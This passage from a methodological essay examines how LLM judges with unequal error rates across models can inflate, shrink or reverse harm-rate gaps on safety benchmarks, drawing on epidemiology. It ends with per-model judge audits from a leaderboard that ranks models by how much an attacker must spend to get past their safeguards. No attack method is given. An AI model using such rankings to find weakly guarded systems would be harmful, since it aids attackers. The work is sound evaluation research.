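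An observed gap larger than m has the right sign. Rearranging the formula gives (mean J) d = D − b. If D is greater than m, it is also greater than b, because b cannot exceed m, so D − b and d are both positive. If D is below −m, it is also below b, because b cannot be less than −m, so D − b and d are both negative.

The guarantee about (mean J) d can help with planning, but it cannot validate a published result because it requires knowing the true gap, which the judge is used to estimate. If testers expect a mean J of about 0.8 and error differences of no more than 5 points, they can expect that no true gap above about 6.25 points will reverse, and decide in advance whether that is good enough.

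The guarantee about the observed gap requires only quantities that testers can get. They publish D, and they can use human labels to put an upper limit on m. They don't need to know either model's true harm rate, or anything about J except that its mean is positive. Schultzberg explains how to find the limit. People label some outputs from both versions being compared, using the same rubric as the judge. Testers then estimate the judge's error rates on each version, calculate the differences, and use the far end of the confidence intervals for those differences as the limit. Since D here means the long-run gap, testers should also compare m with the near end of the gap's confidence interval rather than with the published figure.

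This test would have caught both large reversals above, because neither observed gap was large enough to guarantee that its sign was correct. On Fiedler's biology questions, Mistral Large's observed gap was 12.7 points and its sensitivity difference was 24.2 points. In Li's customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Sol's observed gap was 17.8 points, and it recognised Claude's successes 22.8 points less often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks.

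The test needs many labeled responses when the gaps are small. By Crayton's calculation, detecting a 10-point difference between false-positive rates of about 20% and 30% takes 292 responses per condition that the reference rater labels negative. Sensitivity is harder to check in safety work because harmful responses can be scarce. Suppose people label 100 harmful responses from each model and the judge catches 90 of each. The estimated difference in sensitivity is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −8 to +8 points, so the sample can only support observed gaps above 8 points. If a model is harmful 3% of the time, people would have to read about 3,300 randomly chosen responses to find 100 harmful ones.

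A competent judge usually meets the requirement that the mean J be positive, but testers should check this. The 95% interval for Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3's biology answers ran from −0.06 to 0.25. If the mean J were zero, the observed gap would equal b, and its sign would not indicate which model was better.

### A ratio test for the same purpose

The test based on m often fails to confirm gaps that have the right sign. In the top row of the table of six outcomes, the observed gap is 16.5 points and m is 25, so the test cannot confirm that A is more harmful, although it is. The test allows for the worst case, in which the whole sensitivity difference shows up in the observed gap. Here only about a third of it does, because only about a third of the responses are harmful.

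Comparing ratios avoids part of this problem. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) studies how far unequal measurement errors could explain an apparent effect of an exposure on health. In the terms used here, it shows that if groups A and B have equal true rates, the ratio of A's observed rate to B's cannot exceed M, the larger of s_A / s_B and f_A / f_B.

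If J_B is above zero, an observed ratio r_A/r_B above M means that A really is more harmful than B, so the judge has not reversed the gap. By the definition of M, s_A is at most M s_B and f_A is at most M f_B, so r_A is at most M times the rate that the judge would report for B if B had A's harm rate. If A were no more harmful than B, that hypothetical rate could not exceed r_B, so r_A could not exceed M r_B.

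In the top row of the table, the observed rates of 41% and 24.5% have a ratio of 1.67. The sensitivities have a ratio of 1.36 and the false-positive rates a ratio of 1, so M is 1.36. The observed ratio is greater than M, which confirms the sign. VanderWeele and Li also give a lower limit on the true ratio, which is the observed ratio divided by M. Here that limit is 1.23, and the true ratio is 1.33.

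This test suits a judge that rarely raises false alarms but catches more of the harm in one model than in another. Suppose two models score 12% and 4%, and the judge has sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.70 on them and a false-positive rate of 1% on both. The test based on m fails because the observed gap of 8 points is well below the 20-point difference in sensitivity, but the ratio test succeeds because the observed ratio of 3 is far above the sensitivity ratio of 1.29.

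The ratio test can also fail where the other test succeeds. False-positive rates of 2% and 0.5% differ by only 1.5 points, but their ratio is 4. If the judge flagged none of B's harmless responses, the ratio would be infinite. Passing either test is sufficient, so testers who have bounds on all four error rates can try both.

### Why close rankings are the most fragile

A reader can check a leaderboard by sorting the models by observed harm rate and applying the observed-gap test to each pair of neighbours. If every pair passes, the whole ranking is right, because if A is more harmful than B and B more harmful than C, then A is more harmful than C. If a pair fails, the order of those two models remains uncertain.

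For example, suppose four models score 32%, 26%, 24% and 12%, and each of the judge's error rates differs by at most 5 points between any two models. Only the gap between the middle two scores is smaller than 5 points, so the first model is the most harmful and the last is the least, but the middle two could be in either order.

Crowded leaderboards have smaller gaps between neighboring models. Ten models spread over 18 points have nine gaps averaging 2 points, so at least one gap is 2 points or less. Adding a model within that range splits a gap into two smaller ones. But the differences in the judge's errors between models do not shrink as the models' harm rates get closer, unless the models also write more alike.

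Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, shows how small the gaps at the top of a ranking can be. SWE-bench Verified scores coding agents by running software tests on their solutions to 500 real programming problems. Two of the top submissions solved 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two problems. Using a 2-point margin for a difference that matters, Huang found a stable winner in only 5 of the 45 pairs from the top ten, and 39 pairs were too close to call. The leaderboard doesn't use an AI judge, but if a judge with a mean J of 0.8 had scored those two submissions, an error term of about a third of a point would have been enough to reverse their order.

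A judge can still do well on a ranking as a whole. Li's 35 coding agents solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of their problems, so most pairs were far apart. Each judge put roughly 86% to 90% of pairs in the same order as the software tests did (a Kendall correlation of 0.71 to 0.79). But companies usually choose between a model and its next version, and half of Li's 20 version pairs were less than 5 points apart on the tests.

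Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) warn in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that using models as judges introduces biases that can distort comparisons, and Li credits them with proving that such biases can reverse rankings. Huang reports a change in first place on AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded attempts by AI agents at tasks on websites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first by human experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first by a GPT-4o-mini judge's labels. According to Li, the two agents were 1.7 points apart by the experts' labels.

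## Does equal judge accuracy on both models protect the comparison?

A tester who suspects that a judge treats two models differently might compare its accuracy on each, meaning the share of responses it labels correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the comparison between models can be wrong even when these accuracies are equal. In their example, two models are each harmful 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. The judge would be expected to label 46% of model A's responses harmful and 60% of model B's.

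These figures reveal the error rates behind them. When half of the responses are harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, (s + 1 − f) / 2. Setting this to 0.80 gives s − f = 0.60 for both models. The observed rate is (s + f) / 2, so s + f is 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B. The judge therefore has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 on A, against 0.90 and 0.30 on B. Out of 1,000 responses from each:

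| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful but missed | 120 | 50 |
| Harmless but flagged | 80 | 150 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 200 |
| Observed harm rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each model. On A, most are misses, which lower the observed rate, and on B, most are false alarms, which raise it. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake the same way, so you can't tell from accuracy whether the mistakes raise or lower the rate.

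If a judge mislabels 20% of a model's responses, the measured harm rate can be up to 20 points above or below the true rate. Two equally harmful models could therefore appear up to 40 points apart, even if the judge is 80% accurate on both. High accuracy can also mislead when harm is rare. If 5% of each model's responses are harmful and the judge is 95% accurate on both, it could miss all the harmful responses from one model, giving a measured rate of 0%. For the other model, it could catch all the harmful responses and wrongly flag another 5% of responses as harmful, giving 10%.

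Judge accuracy does limit how far the observed gap can be from the true gap, to at most the sum of the judge's error rates on the two models. If the judge is 98% accurate on each model, an observed gap above 4 percentage points has the right sign.

Some judges give each response a score, and testers choose a threshold above which a response counts as harmful. A common accuracy measure for such judges is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that equal AUC is not enough either, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless responses follow bell curves of the same width and the AUC is 0.91 on both models, but both of B's curves are half a standard deviation higher than A's. If half of each model's responses are truly harmful and the threshold is midway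 between A's two curves, the judge reports a harmful rate of 50% for A and about 63% for B.

### Equal J and a reversed ranking

In the example with 80% accuracy, Youden's J is 0.60 on both models. Equal J means that any difference in sensitivity equals the difference in false-positive rate. The error term b is a weighted average of those two differences, so it equals f_A − f_B at every harm rate:

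D = J d + (f_A − f_B).

The lines from true rate to observed rate are then parallel, and here B's line lies 14 points above A's. Keep the same error rates, but suppose that A is harmful 40% of the time and B 30%. Out of 1,000 responses from each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 400 | 300 |
| Harmful and flagged | 304 | 270 |
| Harmless but flagged | 96 | 210 |
| Observed harm rate | 40% | 48% |
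| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A's true harmful-response rate is 10 points higher than B's, but its observed rate is 8 points lower. The true gap contributes 0.60 × 10 = 6 points, and the difference in false-positive rates subtracts 14. With these error rates, the judge would reverse the ranking whenever A's true rate was higher than B's by less than about 23 points (14 / 0.60).

A high J on both models protects the comparison better than an equal J. If J is at least 0.95 on each model, neither sensitivity can be below 0.95 and neither false-positive rate can be above 0.05. Each error rate can then differ by at most 5 points between the models, so b cannot exceed 5 points. With a J of 0.60 on both, the limit is 40 points. A judge with a J of 0.98 on one model and 0.95 on the other therefore protects the comparison better than a judge with 0.60 on both, even though its J differs between the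 models.

### Agreement and F1

Safety studies often validate a judge with a single agreement figure that pools the responses of several models. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) used a judge to compare seven models on 41,944 prompt-response pairs. Within Google's Gemma family, the judged harm rates were 6.19% for the largest model and 5.1% and 5.3% for the two smaller ones, and the paper reports that the largest was the most harmful. That lead could arise if the judge's false-positive rate were little more than a percentage point higher on the largest model than on the smaller ones.

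The researchers checked the judge against two human annotators on 1,050 pairs. The judge marked 163 as harmful, the first annotator 161 and the second 103. The judge agreed more closely with the first annotator than the two annotators did with each other, which supports using it to estimate the overall harm rate. But the audit averages only 150 pairs per model, far too few to detect a 1-point difference in false-positive rates between two Gemma models.

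Agreement can also be high when a judge misses much of the harm. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise threats, checked its main judge, Llama Guard, against a second judge based on a DeepSeek model. It reports that the two judges agreed on 361 of 400 responses from the trained model (90.25%). But the second judge called safe 26 of the 62 responses that Llama Guard called unsafe. With Llama Guard as the reference, the second judge's sensitivity is 0.58 and its J is 0.54. A judge that called every response safe would have agreed with Llama Guard 84.5% of the time.

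The same check also covered 252 prompts where Llama Guard had called the original model's response unsafe and the trained model's response safe. The second judge agreed that 246 of the trained model's responses were safe, which the researchers present as independent support for the improvement. This support is weak, because a judge that called everything safe would have agreed on all 252. The second judge agreed with both of Llama Guard's verdicts in only 146 cases. After a manual inspection, the researchers suggest that the second judge mainly had a higher threshold for calling the original responses unsafe.

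F1 does not count the harmless responses that the judge labels correctly, so the judge can have the same F1 on two groups and still distort their measured rates by different amounts. Crayton audited 48 responses to each of six kinds of prompt and found a pooled F1 of 0.916, while the false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%. The published counts give an F1 of 0.885 for "Spontaneous" prompts and 0.882 for "Existence" prompts. Yet the scorer overstated the rate of unsupported claims by 14.6 points on the Spontaneous prompts and by 4.2 on the Existence prompts. The gap between them was 33.3 points by the scorer's labels and 22.9 by the reference rater's.

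These samples are small, and Crayton's statistical test could not rule out equal false-positive rates across the six kinds of prompt (p = 0.105). The audit is stronger evidence that a high F1 can hide large differences in these rates than that the rates really differed.

### What J is good for

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend J for choosing between judges. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. They argue mainly that when a judge's error rates are the same for every model, a higher J preserves more of the true gap between models.

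J also does not depend on how common harm is, while accuracy and F1 do. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 on every model. It is about 83% accurate on a model that is harmful 40% of the time and 96% accurate on one that is harmful 5% of the time, while its F1 falls from 0.74 to 0.61. A tester could mistake either change for judge bias between the models, but J is 0.58 for both.

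Collot and colleagues give an example from a private safety dataset of 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. One judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 other responses. Another caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has higher accuracy and F1, but its J is 0.49, compared with 0.61 for the first. If each judge's error rates were the same on every model, a true 10-point gap between two models would appear as 6.1 points with the first judge and 4.9 with the second.

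This advantage is smaller in practice than J suggests, because J does not account for random variation. At the dataset's harm rate, the first judge's observed gap is about 25% larger, but its extra false alarms make its observed rate about 24% noisier. The two judges would therefore need similar numbers of responses to detect a small true gap. If only 3% of responses were harmful, the second judge would do slightly better.

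Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations, each with three judges and five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. This is good evidence for using balanced accuracy to choose a judge. However, each simulated judge had the same error rates on all five models, so the simulations could not test whether balanced accuracy protects against a judge whose error rates differ between models. Collot and colleagues warn that bias towards particular models can distort the measured rates whichever metric testers use.

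*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a safety benchmark for assistants that work with both images and text, used balanced accuracy to set its harm threshold because the two classes were unequal in size. It compared the judge's decisions with the majority vote of three people on 225 responses. A threshold chosen this way can still produce different error rates on different models, as in the AUC example.

### The difference in J as a warning sign

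Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between models, but that difference is zero in the reversed ranking above, so it does not reveal the reversal. It can also suggest a bias where none exists.

Suppose the judge catches 18 points more of A's harmful responses than of B's and wrongly flags 2 points fewer of A's harmless ones. J is then 20 points higher for A. But if the mean harm rate is 10%, b is 0.10 × 18 − 0.90 × 2 = 0, so the judge's errors don't favour either model on those prompts. On prompts with a different mean harm rate, the same errors would favour one of the models.

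Sampling error can also make a difference in judge accuracy hard to detect. On Fiedler's engineering questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.10 lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, but the 95% interval, −0.25 to +0.04, includes zero, so comparing J doesn't clearly reveal a problem. Yet the judge inflated Gemma 3's lead by passing a larger share of its wrong answers than of Qwen's, and the interval for that difference is 7 to 25 points.

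### Reporting the error rates for each model

A single score can't show that a judge has the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate on two models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers measure and report the judge's performance separately for each target model and, in studies that compare jailbreak methods, for each method. They say jailbreak studies rarely do this.

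An audit of the judge needs only four counts for each model: harmful responses flagged, harmful responses missed, harmless responses flagged and harmless responses passed. Crayton recommends publishing these for each group in a comparison, with confidence intervals. If the labelled responses are a random sample from the benchmark, the counts also give the judge's signed error on each model. In the example with 80% accuracy, the signed errors are −4 points for A and +10 for B, which account for the full 14-point distortion. But the signed error changes with the harm rate, so testers who want to apply the audit to other prompts also need the sensitivities and false-positive rates.

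Some studies may already have labels they could divide this way. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 13 of the judge's 14 disagreements with the human labels were missed harm. Counting the harmful responses the judge missed and caught under each training method would test the assumption that it misses the same share of harm under both. With so few misses, similar miss rates in the sample would not rule out a substantial true difference. A much higher miss rate for the staged method would undermine the claim that its measured advantage is conservative.

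## Can the direction of the bias be predicted?

Testers often cannot measure a judge's error rates precisely, but they could still interpret a published gap if they knew which way the errors push it. Epidemiologists have a rule of thumb that misclassification biases a result towards no difference ("towards the null"). VanderWeele and Li observe that researchers still use this rule to justify ignoring measurement error. The reasoning is that if errors can only shrink an effect, a large observed effect means the true one is even larger. The claim that the staged training method's measured advantage is conservative relies on the same reasoning.

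The rule is correct when the judge has the same error rates on both models, because D = J d and J is at most 1. Even then, it describes only the average result. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, notes that chance can still push a single study's result away from the null.

When the error rates depend on the model, the observed gap also includes the error-difference term b, which can be positive or negative regardless of which model is more harmful. Even a very small b can make the observed gap larger than the true one. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a false-positive rate of 2% on two models that are harmful 6% and 4% of the time. The true gap of 2 points then appears as 1.8. If the false-positive rate on the more harmful model rises to just 2.3%, the observed gap becomes 2.1 points. *How far from non-differential does exposure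 or disease misclassification have to be*, a brief report in epidemiology, shows with examples that shrinkage is no longer guaranteed when error rates are only approximately equal.

### The crossing rate

Suppose that two models have the same true harm rate, p. The judge reports f_A + J_A p for model A and f_B + J_B p for model B. These are equal when

p = (f_B − f_A) / (J_A − J_B).

This is the crossing rate. The judge makes A look worse than an equally harmful B on one side of it and better on the other.

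For example, suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 on A, and a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 on B. J is then 0.60 on A and 0.93 on B, so the crossing rate is −0.08 / −0.33, or about 24%.

| True harm rate of both models | A's observed rate | B's observed rate | Observed gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.0% | 11.3% | +4.7 |
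| 24.2% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 0 |
| 30% | 28.0% | 29.9% | −1.9 |
| 50% | 40.0% | 48.5% | −8.5 |

When harm is rare, A looks worse because the judge wrongly flags more of its harmless responses. When harm is common, B looks worse because the judge catches more of its harmful responses.

The same judge can therefore favour different models on mild and severe prompts. Suppose that both models give harmful responses to 10% of a set of mild prompts and 50% of a set of jailbreaks, and that the judge's error rates for each model are the same on both sets. The judged results would suggest that A is worse on everyday requests but resists jailbreaks better, although the models' true rates are identical on both sets. If the benchmark pools the two sets in equal numbers, the judged rates are 28.0% for A and 29.9% for B. This near tie is close to the truth only because the much larger false gaps on the two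 sets run in opposite directions and mostly cancel.

A judge has a crossing rate between 0% and 100% only if it catches more of one model's harm and also wrongly flags less of that model's harmless output, as it does with B here. Such a judge is more accurate on one model, which could happen if its developers tuned it on that model's responses. A judge that flags a larger share of both the harmful and the harmless output of one model makes that model look worse at every harm rate, and a judge with equal J on both models has no crossing rate either.

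If the two models differ in true harm rate, the term b is zero when the mean of their rates equals the crossing rate, and it has opposite signs above and below that rate.

Fiedler's data on answer accuracy contain two crossings of this kind. One is on the mathematics questions, where Mistral Large judged Qwen 2.5's answers more accurately than Gemma 3's. The bias there changes direction at an accuracy of 50%. Both models scored about 74%, so the judge favoured Qwen, but the same error rates would favour Gemma 3 on a harder test where both scored below 50%. The crossing point is uncertain because the 95% interval for the difference in J (−0.25 to +0.02) includes zero.

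On the biology questions, the crossing is at an accuracy of about 16% and both models scored above 70%, so the judge's errors would still have favoured Qwen even if the crossing were really at 30% or 40%.

### Opposite biases in a difference and a ratio

A paper can report that model A's harm rate is 5 percentage points higher than model B's, or that it is twice as high. The judge's errors can make one of these figures too high and the other too low.

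Suppose that 10% of model A's responses are harmful and 5% of model B's are. The judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from both models, but it wrongly flags 10% of A's harmless responses and 6% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2.00 |
| Harmful and flagged | 9.0% | 4.5% | 4.5 points | 2.00 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9.0% | 5.7% | 3.3 points | 1.58 |
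| Observed harm rate | 18.0% | 10.2% | 7.8 points | 1.76 |

The false positives add 3.3 points more to A's rate than to B's, which widens the difference. But they lower the observed ratio, because they add only 1.58 times as much to A's rate as to B's, which is less than the true ratio of 2.

The measured difference is too large and the measured ratio too small for any false-positive rate on A between about 6.9% and 12.7%, if the other numbers stay the same. Below that range, both measures understate the true gap, and above it, both exaggerate it.

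The difference can also shrink while the ratio grows. Suppose 10% of A's responses and 5% of B's are harmful. If the judge never flags a harmless response but catches 60% of A's harmful responses and 50% of B's, the observed rates are 6% and 2.5%. The difference falls from 5 points to 3.5, while the ratio rises from 2 to 2.4.

When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the difference and the ratio can't move in opposite directions. Cappelleri and Chambers describe the bias in that case as predictably towards no effect for a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio. When the error rates differ, a claim that the judge's errors are conservative has to specify the measure. In the example with 18.0% and 10.2%, "at least 1.76 times as harmful" is true but "at least 7.8 points more harmful" is false.

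### Unequal errors in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have simulated this problem with diagnostic tests in place of judges. One scenario in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* used a test that never gave a false positive and detected 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people. The median estimated odds ratio was 1.09 times its true value, so the vaccine looked less effective than it was. With the two detection rates swapped, the median was 0.96 times the true value, so the vaccine looked more effective.

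With a false-positive rate of 1%, this reversal disappeared and every scenario understated the vaccine's effectiveness. The true odds ratio was 0.1 and the disease affected 20% of unvaccinated people, so only about 2.4% of vaccinated people were infected. The false positives therefore raised the measured infection rate proportionally much more among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people, which outweighed the 5-point difference in sensitivity. The direction of the bias can therefore be predictable when one kind of error is known to dominate.

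De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, varied the errors one at a time in simulated populations of 50,000. In their influenza scenario, the true effectiveness of the vaccine was 70%. Unvaccinated people had a 15% risk of influenza, and everyone had a 30% risk of a similar illness from another cause. Missed cases among unvaccinated people and false positives among vaccinated people made the vaccine look less effective, while the opposite errors made it look slightly more effective. Vaccinated people have the lower disease rate, so they correspond to the safer model:

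| Extra error by the judge | On the more harmful model | On the safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | Shrinks the gap | Widens the gap |
| False positives | Widen the gap | Shrink the gap |

The sizes of these effects also differ. Under De Smedt and colleagues' formula, if the test wrongly counted 10% of the other illnesses among vaccinated people as influenza, the estimated effectiveness would fall from 70% to 50%. The same error among unvaccinated people would raise it only to 75%. This is because the formula uses the ratio of the two groups' influenza rates, and the same number of false positives changes the smaller rate, that of the vaccinated group, by a larger proportion.

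If a measurement produces misses but no false positives, the direction of the bias depends only on which group has the higher miss rate. *Quantifying and Adjusting for Disease Misclassification Due to Loss to Follow-Up* examines a study in which researchers had lost track of some workers and might have counted them as alive when they had died. The uncorrected odds ratio for death, comparing the most exposed workers with unexposed workers, was 3.05. Corrected values ranged from 1.65 to 3.33, and were above 3.05 in scenarios where the most exposed workers were more likely to be wrongly counted as alive.

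*The existence of standard-biased mortality ratios due to death certificate misclassification* (Deckert, 2016) treated death certificates as a diagnostic test for heart and circulatory disease. The study covered ethnic Germans who had moved to the Augsburg region from the former Soviet Union. Among the men, deaths attributed to these diseases were 0.82 times the number expected from general German rates. Deckert assumed that certificates for people who died before 70 had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, and varied both for older people.

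When the certificates were equally accurate for migrants and the general population, the observed ratio was always too close to 1, by 13.5% to 40%. When accuracy differed, the observed ratio of 0.82 was compatible with very different true ratios.

| Certificates for migrants aged 70 and over | Certificates for the general population aged 70 and over | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.85 | 0.37 |
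| Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.85 | Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.85 | Sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.70 | 1.16 |

In the last row, the migrants' true death rate was higher, although the 95% interval included 1. Deckert called these scenarios extreme and concluded that the migrants' lower mortality was probably real. Studies of such migrants had also mostly found lower overall mortality, and errors about the cause of death cannot change the total number of deaths.

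In *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) reanalysed the records of Ignaz Semmelweis, who introduced handwashing with chlorine at a Vienna maternity clinic in 1847. The death rate fell by 8.0 percentage points. Semmelweis wanted to measure deaths from childbed fever but counted deaths from all causes. His count therefore included every death from childbed fever (a sensitivity of 100%), but also deaths from other causes.

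Stang and colleagues recalculated the fall under different assumptions about specificity before and after handwashing. The corrected changes ranged from −8.9 to +1.0 points, so at one extreme the fall disappeared. They differed markedly from −8.0 only when the assumed specificity changed between the two periods.

Other causes of death could explain the whole fall only if they had killed roughly 8% of the women without fatal childbed fever before handwashing was introduced, and almost none afterwards. Stang and colleagues found no evidence of such a change. Semmelweis recorded that childbed fever caused 92% of deaths between 1840 and 1842. About a tenth of the women at the clinic died before handwashing was introduced, so other causes killed only about 1 woman in 100. Records like these are needed to judge whether a bias that is possible in a simulation is also plausible in practice.

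### One-sided conclusions from partial knowledge

Semmelweis also had a good argument about the direction of a bias. His hospital had two maternity clinics, and the recorded death rate was higher in the one that trained doctors. When deaths there mounted, the hospital moved ill women to other wards, and deaths on those wards did not appear in the clinic's records. Semmelweis estimated that 60 to 80 women were moved in May 1841, when the clinic admitted 255. The midwives' clinic transferred women only occasionally. Because the doctors' clinic had the higher recorded death rate even though its records missed more deaths, Semmelweis concluded that the true difference was larger than the recorded one.

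The same argument works for a judge. Suppose that model A has the higher observed harm rate, and testers know that the judge is no harsher on A than on B in either error rate. That is, the judge flags no larger a share of A's harmful responses than of B's, and no larger a share of A's harmless ones. Then s_A − s_B and f_A − f_B are both zero or negative, so b, their weighted average, is also zero or negative. Rearranging the formula for the observed gap gives

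(mean J) d = D − b ≥ D.

If the mean J is above zero, the true gap d is positive, so A really is more harmful. Since the mean J cannot exceed 1, d is also at least as large as the observed gap D.

Suppose that A scores 18% and B scores 12%, and testers know only that the judge is no harsher on A than on B. Then A is at least 6 points more harmful. If they also know that the mean J is at most 0.8, the minimum rises to 7.5 points (6 / 0.8). A is also at least 1.5 times as harmful as B, because M, the larger of the two error ratios in VanderWeele and Li's limit, cannot be above 1. The judge therefore cannot have exaggerated either the difference or the ratio.

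The conclusion works in only one direction. If A looks worse and the judge is harsher on A, the observed gap could be inflated or entirely false, so testers need to know how much harsher. Both error rates also matter, and Semmelweis's argument about transfers covers only missed deaths. He also noted that women in the doctors' clinic were generally in poorer health, so more of them might have died of other causes, which would have inflated that clinic's recorded rate.

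If the judge is harsher on A in one error rate and more lenient in the other, the crossing rate can show the direction of the bias. The judge with a crossing at 24.2% reports 24.5% for both models when both true rates are 24.2%. If both observed rates are above 24.5%, both true rates must be above 24.2%, where the judge's errors favour A. Observed rates of 36% for A and 30% for B would therefore mean that A is at least 6 points more harmful, and the true gap would be about 13 points. Observed rates of 16% and 10% have the same 6-point gap but are below the crossing, where the errors favour B, so the true gap would be only about 1.4 points.

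### Evidence that the judge is no harsher on one model

Testers can seldom prove that the judge is no harsher on A, because estimates of its error rates have margins of error. But they only need a limit on how much harsher it could be. This limit, e, is the larger of the upper ends of the confidence intervals for s_A − s_B and f_A − f_B, or zero if both are negative. Then b is at most e, and if D is larger than e, the true gap is at least D − e.

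Suppose A scores 12% and B scores 7%. Human labels show that the judge's sensitivity is between 4 and 20 points lower on A, and the interval for the difference in false-positive rates runs from −0.9 to +0.9 points. Apart from chance variation in the observed gap, testers can conclude that A is at least 4.1 points more harmful. The earlier test would have failed because it compares the 5-point gap with the largest difference in either direction, which is 20 points. The one-sided version ignores leniency towards A because leniency can't create a false gap against A.

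A small audit that finds no difference is weak evidence that the judge's error rates are the same on both models. If its false-positive rate is 1% on both, estimating the difference with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.9 percentage points takes about 1,000 labelled harmless responses from each model. Similarly, a Danish study cited in the vaccine paper found no evidence that the Covid-19 test's sensitivity differed between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but it included few vaccinated people who tested positive.

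The labelled responses should come from the comparison that testers want to interpret. Crayton compared two prompts, "Authority" and "Existence", in two samples of responses. In a balanced sample, the automatic scorer put the rate of unsupported claims 22.9 points higher for Authority, and the reference rater put it 25.0 points higher. In a sample that deliberately included difficult cases, both found a lower rate for Authority, by 19.0 points for the scorer and 5.0 for the rater. The scorer's error in the difference between prompts was therefore about 2 points in the first sample and 14 in the second. These figures have no confidence intervals, but they show why testers can't assume that an audit of hard cases gives the size of the bias in the full benchmark.

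Crayton's matched audit is a better example to follow. Six models each answered 50 questions and then four follow-up prompts per question, and two raters labelled the 1,200 follow-up responses without seeing the scorer's labels or the names of the hypotheses. Crayton then estimated how far the scorer had overstated each of the study's three comparisons. The 95% intervals were 1.3 to 12.8 points for the confident message, 0.3 to 8.5 for a message that also insisted the invented thing existed, and −3.3 to +4.0 for the third comparison. It would have been wrong to assume that the scorer's errors were conservative for the first two comparisons, and the data do not show which way the third was biased.

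Hiding the models' names from the judge is useful but does not establish the premise. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2024) calls it essential in clinical trials to keep the people who assess outcomes from knowing which treatment each patient received. Such blinding prevents deliberate or unconscious favouritism, but it does not remove a bias that comes from how each model writes.

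Agreement between two judges is also weak evidence, because they may share a bias, as Fiedler's two judges did on the biology questions. In Crayton's study, a second automatic judge, Claude Sonnet 5, relabelled the 288 responses in the balanced audit and agreed with the reference rater on 94.8%. Crayton treats this as corroboration rather than independent validation, partly because the second judge used the same responses and reference labels and was also one of the models being tested.

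## Do judges' error rates differ between models in practice?

In July 2026, FAR.AI published its judge's errors separately for each model as part of its AI Security Leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks AI models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports estimated costs of under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

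An automated judge decided whether each attack had worked. It combined three graders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which scored how far a response complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. The judge flagged a response only if all three scores passed their thresholds, a requirement that tends to produce misses rather than false alarms.

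### FAR.AI's error rates by model

The audit covered 600 human-labelled responses from four models. These final counts from Timm and colleagues reflect the relabelling of responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed.

| Model | Harmful responses missed | Miss rate (95% interval) | Harmless responses flagged | False-positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 of 85 | 24.7% (16.8–34.8) | 4 of 87 | 4.6% (1.8–11.2) |
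| Grok 4.3 | 37 of 161 | 23.0% (17.2–30.1) | 2 of 67 | 3.0% (0.8–10.2) |
| GPT-5.5 | None to miss | Unknown | 2 of 100 | 2.0% (0.6–7.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None to miss | Unknown | 0 of 100 | 0.0% (0.0–3.7) |

The first human labels marked five of GPT-5.5's responses as harmful, and the judge had missed all five. A blind relabelling found all five harmless, so the apparent 100% miss rate came from errors in the first labels.

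Relabelling also narrowed the gap between the judge's miss rates for the other two models. Under the first labels, the judge missed 29 of Gemini's 92 harmful responses (31.5%) and 40 of Grok's 163 (24.5%), a difference of 7 points. Under the final labels, the difference is 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +13, so the miss rates could be equal or differ enough to distort a comparison.

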